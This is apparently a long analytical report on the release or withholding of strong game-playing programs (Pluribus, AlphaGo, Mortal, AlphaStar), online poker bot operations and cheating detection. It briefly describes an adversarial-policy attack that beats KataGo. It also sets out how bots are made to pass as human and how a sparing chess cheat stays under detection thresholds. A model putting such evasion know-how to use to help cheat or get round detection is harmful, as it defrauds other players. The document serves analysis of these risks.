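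Neo, the students' program, was competitive with university programs in the computer poker contests but did not dominate them. The best-known claim about Neo is that it beat them. Bloomberg reported that it finished ahead of entries from Carnegie Mellon and Alberta in 2012 and 2013, and said this showed it was among the best in the world. But Neo won none of the six events in 2012. Alberta's Hyperborean won three, Slumbot two and an Australian program called Little.Rock one. In no-limit, the game Carnegie Mellon had entered, Neo's best result was third, one place behind Carnegie Mellon. In 2013 Neo won a two-player limit event that eliminated the weakest program round by round, and Hyperborean came second. In no-limit that year, Carnegie Mellon's program finished in the top three and Neo did not.

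These contests are also a poor guide to how much a program would earn from people. Hyperborean, which was not built to exploit an opponent's mistakes, won every one of its matches in the two-player no-limit event in 2012, but Little.Rock finished with more chips because it took so many from the weakest entrants. A cheat wants chips more than match wins, so Neo's record of its opponents' habits may have been worth more than a top-three finish. According to PokerNews' *Behind the Curtain*, an interview with Chellel, the group's software was making money on every major poker site by 2012.

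BF Corp grew by franchising. Partners rented offices, hired staff and ran the software, and the group took a share of their winnings. It offered different versions of the program for high and low stakes and for other kinds of poker. Leaked emails and internal documents show that it was making $10 million a year at one point. By 2015, sites were using software to screen for bots, and BF Corp hired programmers to make its program behave more like a person. Later it dropped the franchises and sold the program to anyone who wanted it. Bloomberg does not date this change, but if it came before July 2019, anyone with money could already buy a working cheating program when Brown and Sandholm decided that releasing their code was too dangerous.

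Some of this story comes from the program's creators, who had reasons to present their work as brilliant. Chellel spent a year on the story and met three of them in Armenia because he could not travel to Russia. They told him they wanted a more public role. The leaked documents are stronger evidence of the size of the business than the creators' account is of the program's quality.

"It's not difficult to use software that can play basically unbeatable poker," Chellel told PokerNews. In his view, the group's real skill was running bots that win a modest amount over a long period and pass for people. If he is right, Pluribus's code would have been of little use to an organization like BF Corp, which already had a good enough strategy and had spent years on the harder part. However, Chellel was speaking in 2024, and strong software was probably harder to find in 2019.

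### What a cheat could have earned with Pluribus

Pluribus's margin of about 5 big blinds per 100 hands and Facebook AI's figure of $1,000 an hour at a $100 big blind together imply about 200 hands an hour. At a table with a $1 big blind, the same program would earn

(5 ÷ 100) × 200 × $1 = $10 an hour

before the site's fees. A computer able to run it cost a little under $2,000, so the cheat would need 200 hours to pay for the machine. That is five weeks of full-time play, or just over eight days if the program never stops. With a 10-cent big blind, the income falls to $1 an hour and the computer takes 2,000 hours to pay off.

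A cheat's winnings would also depend heavily on luck. The professionals' match had a standard error of 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but only after the AIVAT correction, which reduced the effect of luck about as much as playing ten times as many hands. A cheat's real winnings get no such correction, and without it the standard error would have been about √10 times as large, or 79 thousandths. Over the 40,000 hands it takes to earn back the price of the computer, the expected win at a $1 big blind is $2,000, with a standard deviation of about $1,600. Roughly one cheat in ten would have lost money at the tables by then.

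Fees could wipe out the rest. If the average pot is 8 big blinds and the site takes 5% of it, the fee is 0.4 of a big blind per hand. Split among six players, that averages almost 7 big blinds per 100 hands for each, which is more than Pluribus's entire margin. Many sites cap the fee, and some return part of it to regular customers (*rakeback*), so the cost varies. But if Pluribus had played only professionals at small stakes, it might well have lost money.

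Nobody would have to run it against professionals, of course. Ordinary players make more mistakes, and a program that simply plays well collects from many of them without trying to. There are reasons for caution about how much more it would win, though:

- Pluribus never adapts to its opponents, so it would leave behind some of the money that Neo was designed to pick up.
- In a six-player game, one player's mistake does not always benefit the strongest player at the table. Somebody who calls too often may ruin a good bluff and hand the chips to a third person.
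- The tests fixed the number of players and the size of their stacks, and neither stays fixed at a real table.

The first two points limit the gain from weak opponents. The third could make the program play worse than it did in the test, and nobody outside the team has been able to find out by how much. The figure of $10 an hour at that table is therefore a guess, and could be much too high or much too low.

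A real operation provides a rough check on the guess. SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site* describes a leak in the summer of 2020 that exposed a ring of bots on 50 sites. The leaked files covered 60,000 sessions, $3 million in winnings and $675,000 in rakeback, or about $61 a session, including $11 of rakeback. SEON sells fraud-detection software, so it has an interest in making such rings look alarming, and its figures omit session lengths and stakes. Still, the imaginary cheat with Pluribus would need six hours to earn $61. The ring made its money through volume, as one would expect of a business that earns a few dollars an hour per seat.

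### How sites respond, and why some do not

Sites look for accounts that play like machines, and can permanently close them and seize the money in them. The threat matters more to a cheat who earns little. Someone who earns $10 an hour and keeps $1,000 on the site has to play undetected for 100 hours to cover the loss of one account. Sandholm and Brown were relaxed about bots in 2017 because of this kind of calculation.

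It is hard to say whether sites catch enough bots to make running them unprofitable. An account's winnings are poor evidence that it is a bot, because luck outweighs a small edge for a long time, which is also why 10,000 hands were barely enough to show that Pluribus could beat professionals. Chellel told PokerNews that identifying a bot with certainty takes a great many hands, and that no site can keep every bot out. The large sites also publish little about how they search for bots or how many they find. In a radio interview, *Poker bots have invaded online gambling* (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024), Chellel gave a commercial reason for this reticence, which is that bots pay fees like everyone else. The obvious way to test Brown and Sandholm's concern would be to compare the number of bots that sites caught each year before and after 2019, but there are no reliable totals.

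Poker sites also have an incentive to control bots. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes hobbyists who are tired of losing and are quitting the game. Without them, the professionals have nobody to win from and the sites have no fees to collect. Moneymaker told Chellel that the game might not exist in a few years unless somebody got the bots under control.

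Some operators, particularly private poker clubs, have themselves used *liquidity bots* to keep games going at quiet hours, because new customers leave if they find empty tables. Chellel suspects that new poker sites use these bots too. In 2020 the people behind BF Corp set up Deeplay to supply them. According to PokerNews, an operator can adjust how often the bots win, so that customers win often enough to stay longer but still lose in the end. Keeping Pluribus private did not protect customers from such operators, who can buy bots from Deeplay.

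Deeplay's founders now say they want to repair the game. They have proposed matching players of similar ability, as a tennis club would, to make poker friendlier to beginners. They also make the bots, so they would profit from fixing a problem they have already profited from. One of them told Chellel that they were only playing "a capitalism game" that others had designed.

### GGPoker's ban in 2026

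On October 15, 2026, GGPoker, a large international poker site, banned its players from running any third-party poker software alongside its own. The ban was a response to a kind of cheating that required no skill at poker, rather than to programs like Pluribus, which people had warned about in 2019.

In late September a security researcher had revealed that attackers had been watching players' screens, and so could see their cards. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that the attackers allegedly targeted about 30 high-stakes players. They got in through ordinary add-on software. According to *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (Miller, 2026), the makers of one such program, Jurojin, said that between June 2025 and January 2026 an attacker had sometimes replaced the update sent to a group of its users with a tampered version. The Spanish professional Ignacio Moron estimates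 that he lost between $100,000 and $200,000 to one account, including $60,000 in 15 minutes. Seeing the other players' cards is worth far more than playing as well as Pluribus, which would have needed about 60 hours to win $60,000 from professionals, even at a $100 big blind.

About 100 other players had complained to poker sites about the account years earlier, according to the professional Patrick Leonard. One site caught the account within a week of play, banned it, confiscated $100,000 and refunded the people it had cheated. Leonard, who represents that site, said the staff did not know how the player was cheating but could tell that he "had more information than other players".

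Walsh (2026), in *GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident*, lists the ten programs that GGPoker named. They include PokerTracker 4 and Hand2Note, which record hands and display statistics about opponents, and Jurojin and Intuitive Tables, the two programs the attackers had compromised. The list also includes the odds calculator Equilab and AutoHotkey, a general tool for automating keystrokes. None of them plays poker at a professional level. GGPoker said it banned such tools because it could not see or control what they did with a player's information.

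USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4* (2026) reports that from December 1, GGPoker's software would look for banned programs and warn the player. Players who ignored the warnings could be suspended or permanently banned. Many of these programs were already banned at GGPoker's tables. The change would most affect players who use a tracker for another site on the same computer, because GGPoker would no longer run while the tracker was open.

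GGPoker also announced a new check on winnings, which compares a player's decisions in every hand with the cards the opponents held and looks for people who are right more often than any honest style of play would allow. This is a sensible way to catch someone who can see hidden cards. But Pluribus could not see them, and like any strong player it would have folded some winning hands and called with some losing ones. For bots and real-time assistance, GGPoker relies on separate checks that it had before the scandal.

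### Whether withholding Pluribus made a difference

Chellel said in 2024 that poker bots had become more widespread and much cheaper over the previous five years, almost exactly the time since Pluribus appeared. PokerNews' *Top Stories of 2024 #3* ranked botting among the year's main concerns. Brown and Sandholm's decision to withhold the code did not keep strong bots out of online poker, but they had claimed only that the risks of publishing it outweighed the benefits.

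The spread of bots fits several explanations. Withholding the code may have made no difference, because cheats had their own programs and computing kept getting cheaper. The published pseudocode may have helped some of them, in which case the team withheld too little. Or bots might have spread faster if the code had been public. No one can know how bots would have spread if Pluribus had been released, and without good counts from before and after 2019, even a rough comparison is impossible.

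Organized cheating groups had the least to gain from a release of Pluribus, since they already had profitable strategies and knew how to run bots at scale. An amateur with some programming skill had more to gain, because a working superhuman program would have saved them the hardest part of the job. They would still have had to connect it to a site, and the income at low stakes was small and uncertain.

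Pluribus stood out because it could beat professionals, which a cheat needs to do only at tables full of them. Those tables mostly play for high stakes, where Pluribus's margin would have been worth hundreds of dollars an hour. They also draw a small group of regulars who know one another's play and compare notes, as they did about the account that could see their cards. Publishing the code would probably have produced more amateur bots at low-stakes tables and a few dangerous ones at high-stakes tables. That would have been a real but modest addition to the harm from a trade that already earned one group $10 million a year.

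## Go, chess and other games where strong programs became public

Anyone with a good graphics card can now run a Go or chess program that beats the world champion. Chess players had such programs for years before AlphaZero. Go players waited a little over two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, because DeepMind published its methods but did not release its programs, and other people had to rebuild them.

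### What DeepMind said about keeping AlphaGo

DeepMind retired AlphaGo in May 2017, after it had beaten Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) promised one more paper and a teaching tool, and released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. They hoped that other developers would "pick up the baton" and build strong Go programs. According to the American Go Association's *In surprise announcement, AlphaGo retires; DeepMind to release 50 self-play games* (2017), DeepMind did not plan to release the program widely, but its co-founder Demis Hassabis was happy for others to use the research.

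DeepMind gave a reason that October, in a public Q&A on Reddit about AlphaGo Zero, a new version trained without human games. When a user asked about plans to open-source AlphaGo, David Silver, who led the research, answered that releasing code is always complex and that AlphaGo had "a prohibitively intricate codebase". He did not mention danger or cheating. Another user guessed that the code depended on internal libraries belonging to other Google teams.

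That reason is plausible for withholding the code, but it does not explain withholding the weights. DeepMind had published the network's design, so outsiders could have written their own software to run the weights. Two later projects show that this works. Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo followed the AlphaGo Zero design separately, and each project's software could run the other's weights. Silver's answer did not address releasing the weights alone.

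In the same session, three amateurs wanted help with a composed position sometimes described as the hardest Go problem ever. They believed its published solutions were wrong. Silver asked Fan Hui, a professional who worked with DeepMind, and reported that AlphaGo would solve it. Another user replied that nobody doubted this but people wanted to see the solution. The amateurs offered to work with DeepMind, but Silver had explained elsewhere in the session that AlphaGo's people and hardware had moved to other projects.

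DeepMind treated AlphaZero much the same way. In its first match against Stockfish, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, and DeepMind published ten of them. Critics objected to the playing conditions. The December 2018 paper reported a longer match of 1,000 games, of which the Chessprogramming wiki counts about 200 as published. The writer gwern found the new comparison fairer but noted that it again came without trained models or source code. Outsiders had been running their own versions for years by the time DeepMind published a new implementation of the algorithm in OpenSpiel, its public collection of game software. Madeleine Birchfield reported the release on a chess programming forum in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*.

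### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The network in AlphaGo Zero takes a board position and outputs *v*, an estimate of who will win, and *p*, a probability for each possible move. Before each move, the program searches about 1,600 continuations, spending more of them on moves that seem good or that it has hardly explored. The share of the search that each move receives, written π, is usually a better guide to which move to play than *p*, because it comes from looking ahead.

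When the game ends, the program knows the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity smaller:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared term penalizes bad predictions of the winner, the sum over moves *a* pulls the network's probabilities toward the search's, and the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. If the network gave a move 50% and the search then used 1,200 of its 1,600 continuations on it, training pushes the 50% toward 75%, and the next search starts from that improved estimate.

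According to a questioner in Silver's session, developers on the computer Go mailing list found AlphaGo Zero's algorithm easy enough to implement from the paper but had no hope of matching its training. Julian Schrittwieser of DeepMind replied that the algorithm mattered more, and pointed to how much more efficiently AlphaGo Zero had trained than its predecessor. The developers were right about 2017, but within two years rebuilds of the program had shown that Schrittwieser was right too.

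### The rebuilds

Leela Zero came first, before the end of 2017. Its author, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, asked for help with the computing, and volunteers donated time on their graphics processors, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Leela as coming without trained weights, which is true of the source code but misleading, since the volunteers donated that time to compute weights that everyone could use.

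Facebook, which had the computing power in house, announced on May 2, 2018 that it was releasing both the code and the trained model of ELF OpenGo under a license that lets anyone reuse them (Tian and Zitnick, 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). ELF OpenGo had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and in a later paper its record was 20 wins out of 20. The program ran on a single graphics processor and took about 50 seconds a move, while the professionals could think for as long as they liked.

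Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook reimplemented AlphaZero in *ELF OpenGo*. They wrote that the approach was "very difficult, if not impossible, to reproduce, study, improve upon, and extend" because training took more computing than most researchers could get and DeepMind's code and models were unavailable. DeepMind's published descriptions also left out the constant that balances promising moves against unexplored ones and the number of past games AlphaZero kept for training. The Facebook team filled these gaps with its own choices or with settings from the earlier AlphaGo Zero paper.

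The team's main training run used 2,000 graphics processors for 16 days and reached superhuman strength after nine. It produced 20 million practice games. At around 200 moves a game and 1,600 continuations a move, that comes to about six trillion board evaluations, which is why nearly all the hardware was used to play games and only eight processors to train the model. One weakness in the evidence is that the model that beat the professionals was an earlier prototype. The team had changed the code while training the prototype, so nobody could reproduce it exactly. The claim that the reproducible model is superhuman rests on a rating about 150 points above the prototype's.

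The release also helped correct one of Facebook's own claims. Tian and Zitnick first reported 200 wins and no losses against Leela Zero. The Leela Zero team told them that a flaw in the setup had given Leela Zero less time per move, and a day later Facebook published a corrected score of 198 to 2. Leela Zero, in turn, sometimes trained on data from ELF's stronger networks, which probably sped up its learning.

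Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a superhuman Go program, and fourteen months later withheld the poker program Pluribus. The Go announcement does not mention cheating. Different people made the two decisions, and no outside company held a license on ELF, but the simplest explanation for the difference is that far more money is at stake in online poker than in online Go.

KataGo made the expense much less of a barrier. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, introduced it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). He gave the network extra things to predict during training, such as the opponent's next move and which player would end up owning each point on the board. A finished game normally gives the network one fact about the outcome, the winner, and ownership adds 361 more, one for each point.

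KataGo overtook ELF's final model after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, or 513 processor-days, against about 32,000 for ELF's full run. Wu counted how often each program ran its network and estimated the advantage at a factor of about 50. In two 400-game matches against ELF on one graphics processor, KataGo won 246 and 254 games. At a dollar an hour for a rented processor, KataGo's training would have cost about $12,000 and ELF's about $770,000. *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview with Eric Jang, reports that the price of a strong Go program has fallen to a few thousand dollars of rented computing, with a language model helping to write the code.

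Volunteers adapted Leela Zero to chess in 2018 and trained the new program, Leela Chess Zero, on donated computing power. In 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an independent tournament. Nobody outside DeepMind could repeat AlphaZero's disputed match, so this was the best available test of the claim that AlphaZero's method could beat the strongest conventional engine.

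Public programs also let outsiders find faults. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, by then the strongest public Go program, which had more than 15,000 processor-days of training. The researchers trained a second program to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It was bad at Go and won by luring KataGo into a particular kind of blunder. Strong human players learned the method and could beat KataGo with it too. A program that beats champions in normal play can therefore still lose to someone who has studied its flaws. The attack needed a very large number of games against KataGo, and a developer who controls access can refuse to allow that, so DeepMind never had to find out whether AlphaGo had the same weakness.

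### How professional Go changed

AlphaGo influenced professionals before any of them could run it. When Ke Jie played it in 2017, he had been able to study the games it had played online earlier that year, and he opened by claiming a corner in a way that few people used and AlphaGo favored. That December, DeepMind released AlphaGo Teach, a large collection of opening sequences with the program's evaluation of each. Later that month Ke Jie won a tournament and, according to a translation in the forum thread *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, seems to have complained that his opponent had memorized AlphaGo's openings. He had left the known sequences early to get a real game.

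Several studies have measured the change, all in roughly the same way. A superhuman program compares the move a professional played with the best move it can find. If White would have had a 52% chance of winning after the best move and has 49% after the move actually played, the difference is recorded as a loss of three percentage points. Researchers can do this for old games as easily as for new ones, but only with a program they can run themselves, so these studies depend on the public rebuilds.

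Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, applied the method to 749,190 moves by professionals, before and after a strong program became public. Afterward, the professionals' moves were better by a statistically significant margin and matched the program's more often, and their mistakes were fewer and smaller. With so many moves, even a tiny improvement would be statistically significant, so the pattern of the gains is more informative. They were greatest early in the game, when the outcome is most uncertain. Players can also prepare best at home for this part of the game, because openings repeat and middle games rarely do. An October 2023 draft by Choi and colleagues also reports that younger players, and players in countries with more exposure to AI, gained more.

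*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. To judge the moves, a program generated 58 billion alternative positions, about 10,000 for each move. Professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. This suggests that players were experimenting as well as copying.

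In apparent contrast, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and found that the programs advanced players' knowledge but reduced its diversity. Both results can hold, because a move can be new compared with seventy years of records and still become the move that everyone plays the following year, which is roughly what Ke Jie complained about.

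Most of the evidence suggests that professionals learned from having a strong program of their own rather than from the news of AlphaGo. A 2021 draft by Choi and colleagues compares moves before and after the first public release of a strong program, rather than before and after the match with Lee Sedol. But DeepMind was publishing games and analysis in the same period, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) gives stronger evidence. It found, in 1.3 million professional moves, that players came to decide more like the programs once they could see the programs' reasoning, such as the expected replies and the estimated chances of winning. Seeing only the moves had not been enough. The paper also compared players with and without access to such programs, and only those with access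 improved. Players who got access early may have been more ambitious, so some of that difference could be due to motivation.

AlphaGo Teach falls between releasing a program and withholding it, since it made AlphaGo's evaluations public but not the program. Ke Jie's complaint suggests that it worked, at least for the openings. But players could not use it to analyze positions from their own games, which is the purpose of having a program on one's own computer.

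### Cheating where the engines are free

People who cheat at chess have never needed a leaked program, because Stockfish is free. Online chess survives partly because sites can run the engine too, to detect cheating.

Chess sites combine reports from players with software that looks for engine-like play, and human reviewers may make the final decision. Suppose honest players of a certain strength choose the engine's favorite move 55% of the time. In a 40-move game they would average 22 matches, and would reach 30 about once in a hundred games. One such game proves nothing on a site with many thousands of players. Ten games at the same rate would give 300 matches where the site expected 220, which is about eight standard deviations too many to be plausibly explained by luck.

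A careful cheat is much harder to catch. Someone who consults the engine for three moves a game raises the number of moves that match the engine's by only about 1.35 per game, because an honest player would have found 55% of those moves anyway. The excess would take nearly 90 games to reach four standard deviations, and a large site can't use a much looser threshold without accusing honest people.

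Sites and players therefore look at other signs as well. Contributors to the GitHub discussion *Should I release the trained model of my mahjong AI?* (Equim-chan) describe several. Cheats often spend the same amount of time on every move, although taking back a piece needs no thought and a complicated position needs a lot. They also find strange but correct moves, such as a quiet king move in the middle of a fight. One contributor estimated having met fewer than 50 cheats since starting to play online in about 2014, and did not think Stockfish had destroyed online chess. This is one player's impression and leaves out cheats who went unnoticed.

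Go programs were too weak to help professionals in 2010, but some professionals have since used them to cheat. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association, which governs the game in South Korea, suspended a teenage professional for a year for using a program during an online match.

The chess experience is less reassuring than it looks because chess differs from poker in two ways. Most online chess players compete for rating points, so a cheat gains little that could pay for hardware or staff. Both chess players also see the whole board, so a reviewer can compare the move played with a single best move. In poker, that comparison takes many more hands because cards are hidden and players bluff. Mahjong players also hide their tiles, and a developer of a mahjong program had to think about them in 2022.

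### DouZero and Mortal

*DouZero* (2021) introduced a program for DouDizhu, a popular Chinese card game in which two "peasants" play together against a "landlord". The developers trained it on one server with four graphics processors, and it ranked first among 344 programs on Botzone, a site where game programs compete. They released the code and published complete games picked at random. In 2023, a user who wanted the mahjong program Mortal to be fully open cited DouZero as the example to follow.

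The developer Equim-chan had already built a tool that reviewed people's mahjong games using an older program, akochan. In early 2022, after nearly a year's work, Equim-chan finished Mortal, a much stronger replacement for akochan, and asked the mahjong community whether to publish the weights. Nobody had shown that Mortal was superhuman, but Equim-chan thought it was probably as strong as an early version of Suphx, Microsoft's mahjong program. Equim-chan later explained that Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site, had refused to give Mortal a test account because an individual rather than a company had developed it.

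There were good arguments for releasing the weights. Other researchers would save the time and money of training, players could analyze their games on their own computers, and withholding the weights would not stop cheats from training their own model with the public code and selling it for more. Equim-chan's one worry was that cheats would use Mortal in ranked games, and people were already selling bots based on akochan for the online game Mahjong Soul.

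Equim-chan, a hobbyist, looked for precedents and found two. Stockfish was public, while OpenAI kept the weights of its language model GPT-3 private and sold access to the model as a service. Equim-chan had heard that OpenAI did this for fear of misuse, and added that the model's commercial value might be another reason. Equim-chan proposed to follow OpenAI's approach by offering game reviews online and keeping the weights private.

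In April 2022 Equim-chan published the code without the weights, the training data or the training settings. A commenter argued that this was the worst combination, because ordinary players couldn't train a model and cheats could. Equim-chan agreed that this was a good point, but replied that cheats would still have to work out the data and settings themselves. Commenters disagreed about how much a stronger program would help cheats. One thought it would change little, since akochan bots already dominated the rooms where players climb the rankings fastest. Another reported that people who took money to raise customers' rankings had got stuck just below the top rank with akochan and were waiting for something better. If the second account is right, releasing the weights would have added to the risk of cheating, though only at the highest rank.

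Equim-chan's view changed during the discussion. By May the plan was to release the weights once ordinary players had a convenient review tool. Equim-chan reasoned that a cheat needs only to beat 95% of people, which does not take much training, so withholding the weights would make cheating less convenient but no rarer. In August the plan changed again, and the final note says there were no plans to release the model. Cheating was the biggest concern in the original post, but the reason given for this decision was that the online version already did what Equim-chan had wanted the program to do.

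The service, unlike downloadable weights, depended on Tenhou's goodwill and the author's continued interest. In September 2022 a commenter wrote that Tenhou had "purged" the site and that everyone now regretted the decision on the weights. Another complained the next year that the project had come to look like an advertisement for an analysis website.

Other people's weights for Mortal did become public. *Mortal-S42* was public by September 2026. Its developers trained it on more than a million recorded games from Tenhou's top room, without Equim-chan's original weights. They tested it against two community versions whose file names are dated March 2024, about a year and a half after Equim-chan's decision. In 2,000 games against each, Mortal-S42 had a slightly better average placing, but both differences were within the margin of error. The network has only 10.8 million weights and runs on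 an ordinary processor.

Another release, *Mortal V4 582500*, comes with a warning that gaming platforms may restrict automated play and that users are responsible for how they use it. Keeping the original weights private had delayed the spread of strong mahjong programs, but others could train a replacement using the public code and recorded games of strong players.

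## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: agents that were shown but not handed over

In 2019 DeepMind and OpenAI each let members of the public play against a program that had beaten professionals at a video game. AlphaStar played StarCraft II under anonymous accounts on the game's regular server. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 for four days in April against anyone who signed up. Both companies published papers about their programs but did not release the trained networks.

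Video games have owners, unlike Go, chess and poker. Blizzard runs the servers on which people play StarCraft II and occasionally changes the game's rules, and Valve does the same for Dota 2. Either company can block a program, and a rule change can suddenly weaken a trained network.

### How AlphaStar learned

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands up to hundreds of units in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own forces. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A program that started from random moves, as Pluribus did, would get stuck. For example, if it had learned to fight with ground troops, its first attempts at using aircraft would be clumsy and lose,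 so it would stop using them long before it could learn to use them well.

AlphaStar first learned by copying people. DeepMind trained the network to predict each player's next action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Further training on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players raised its win rate against a strong built-in opponent from 87% to 96%. Imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players. In later training, DeepMind drew build orders (the first 20 buildings and units a player makes) at random from the recordings and sometimes rewarded the program for following one, so that it kept practicing strategies it would otherwise have dropped.

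The next stage was practice against other programs. Ordinary self-play works badly here because StarCraft II strategies beat one another in circles, like rock, paper and scissors, and a program that meets only its latest self can go round the circle without improving. DeepMind set up a *league* instead, in which the programs in training also played frozen copies of earlier versions. If a program wins a share *w* of its games against a frozen opponent, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to

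(1 − *w*)ᵖ,

where a larger *p* concentrates the practice on the hardest opponents. Take *p* = 2 and three opponents that the program beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The formula gives them 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the program plays about 71% of these games against its hardest opponent and only 1% against its easiest.

Twelve programs trained at once. Three were *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races (sides with different units and buildings), and they trained to beat every opponent. The other nine were *exploiters*, which trained to find weaknesses. Three exploiters played only against the main agents, and six looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league and often reset the exploiter to the imitation stage, so that it would look for new weaknesses.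 By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

Anyone trying to reproduce AlphaStar would need a lot of hardware. For each of the twelve programs, DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at once on about 4,200 ordinary processor cores, while 16 of Google's AI accelerators chose the moves. A learner with 128 accelerator cores, equivalent to 16 more accelerators, trained on the games at about 50,000 steps a second, and the matches switched to the updated network every ten seconds. Together, the twelve programs ran 192,000 matches at once for 44 days. Even at a dollar an hour for each accelerator, the accelerators alone would have cost about $400,000, compared with $144 for Pluribus's blueprint.

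The finished AlphaStar needed only one high-end consumer graphics card, so its weights would have given anyone with a good gaming computer an opponent at Grandmaster level, the highest league on the server. Its training code would have been of little use to most people in 2019.

### The games on Blizzard's server

Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* set out the terms for AlphaStar's games on the ladder, the system that matches players of similar ratings. For players who opted in, wins and losses against AlphaStar counted toward their ratings as usual. Blizzard said AlphaStar would play only a small number of games and did not reveal when. DeepMind wanted its opponents to play as they normally would, which they might not do if they knew they were facing a machine.

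Players tried to identify AlphaStar in online games. CGTN's *Where's AlphaStar?* (2019) quotes a Reddit user who thought the program could be recognized in replays because viewers could not see the groups it organized its units into. DeepMind's team stopped testing a partly trained version after 50 games, while its rating was still rising, because players had identified it. The team used several accounts for the final test.

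AlphaStar's final rating comes from 90 games, 30 with each race. It did best as Protoss, at 6,275 points, and worst as Zerg, at 5,835. Ninety games are enough for a reasonable estimate of how it does against opponents unfamiliar with it, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and study it.

The professionals who knew AlphaStar best were impressed but did not think it unbeatable. Dario Wünsch (TLO), who advised the team and co-authored the paper, praised its precise control in DeepMind's announcement but said that it "doesn't feel superhuman". Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) could still spot some of its weaknesses. He had lost all five games to an earlier version in December 2018, when the program could see more of the map at once and act more often, but had then beaten a prototype with a more limited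 view.

### What DeepMind published, and why it may have kept the rest

Vinyals and colleagues supplied replays of every game AlphaStar had played online, a file with the network's design and training settings, and pseudocode for the imitation stage, the later training and the league. They also pointed readers to the game interface and the human games, which were already public. They gave no reason for withholding the weights and the code that ran the league.

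DeepMind probably kept the code because of the work needed to release it rather than because of the provisional patent filing, since a patent does not depend on secrecy. The code was written for Google's accelerators and data centers, and cleaning it up would have helped only the few organizations able to run it. This does not explain why DeepMind also kept the weights, which would have taken almost no work to publish. It may have wanted to protect its investment in them, though it never sold AlphaStar as a product.

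DeepMind also depended on Blizzard, which had let AlphaStar onto the ladder and supplied the recorded games. Blizzard would have had good reason to worry about a Grandmaster-level program on thousands of home computers, because a ladder is worth little to players who suspect their opponents are machines. But there is no public evidence that Blizzard asked DeepMind to hold the weights back, and Blizzard's terms for the ladder games do not mention the subject.

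Some StarCraft players who studied the ladder games thought AlphaStar carried out a few good plans with superb control but adapted poorly. They also thought DeepMind declared victory because beating the best players would have taken another breakthrough. Tencent researchers later found some support for the criticism of AlphaStar's play in the published replays. When it played Zerg against Zerg, it built only four types of fighting or support unit across all of its games. If the critics are right, DeepMind also had a reason to keep the weights, since players with their own copies would soon have found the program's faults, as outsiders later did with KataGo. But this is speculation about motives, and the evidence fits equally well with a team that had met its goal and moved on.

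Habit may be the simplest explanation for why DeepMind didn't release AlphaStar's weights. It had released pseudocode and selected games for AlphaZero but no weights, and it did much the same with AlphaStar.

### Rebuilding AlphaStar on less hardware

The Chinese technology company Tencent had been working on StarCraft II programs before AlphaStar's paper came out. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes Tencent researchers' attempt to follow DeepMind's method with much less computing power.

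| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| Races and maps | All three races, four maps | Zerg against Zerg, one map |
| Recorded human games | 971,000 | 309,571 |
| Weights in the network | 139 million | 20 million |
| Matches running at once | 192,000 | 6,720 |
| Accelerators | 3,072 TPU cores (Google's AI chips) | 144 graphics processors |
| Ordinary processor cores | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Training time | 44 days | 57 days |

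Their system produced practice games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and learned from them at about 1/30 of its rate. The first version copied AlphaStar's league as closely as the hardware allowed. It kept improving, but in every attempt the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks.

The exploiters were a large part of the problem. In DeepMind's league, an exploiter could go from the imitation stage to seriously threatening the main agent in about a day. The same amount of practice would have taken more than ten days on Tencent's hardware. With shorter training periods, the exploiters stayed too weak for the main agent to learn anything from them, and fell further behind as it improved.

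Han and colleagues conclude that a faithful copy can't succeed with so little computing power, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of computing power because they also used a much smaller network and trained only on games between Zerg players. They suspect these two choices explain why their program was weaker than AlphaStar after the imitation stage. A copy with DeepMind's network and all three races might have done better, but it would have trained more slowly.

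Their solution was to give the league more help:

- They trained six versions of the imitation program on games that featured a particular unit or tactic, and started some exploiters from those.
- Some exploiters could continue from a promising earlier version instead of starting again.
- A few hand-written rules nudged the main agent toward sensible responses, such as preparing a defense against aircraft after seeing one.
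- Late in the training, they limited how far the main agent's opening play could drift from its previous version, and it improved much faster.

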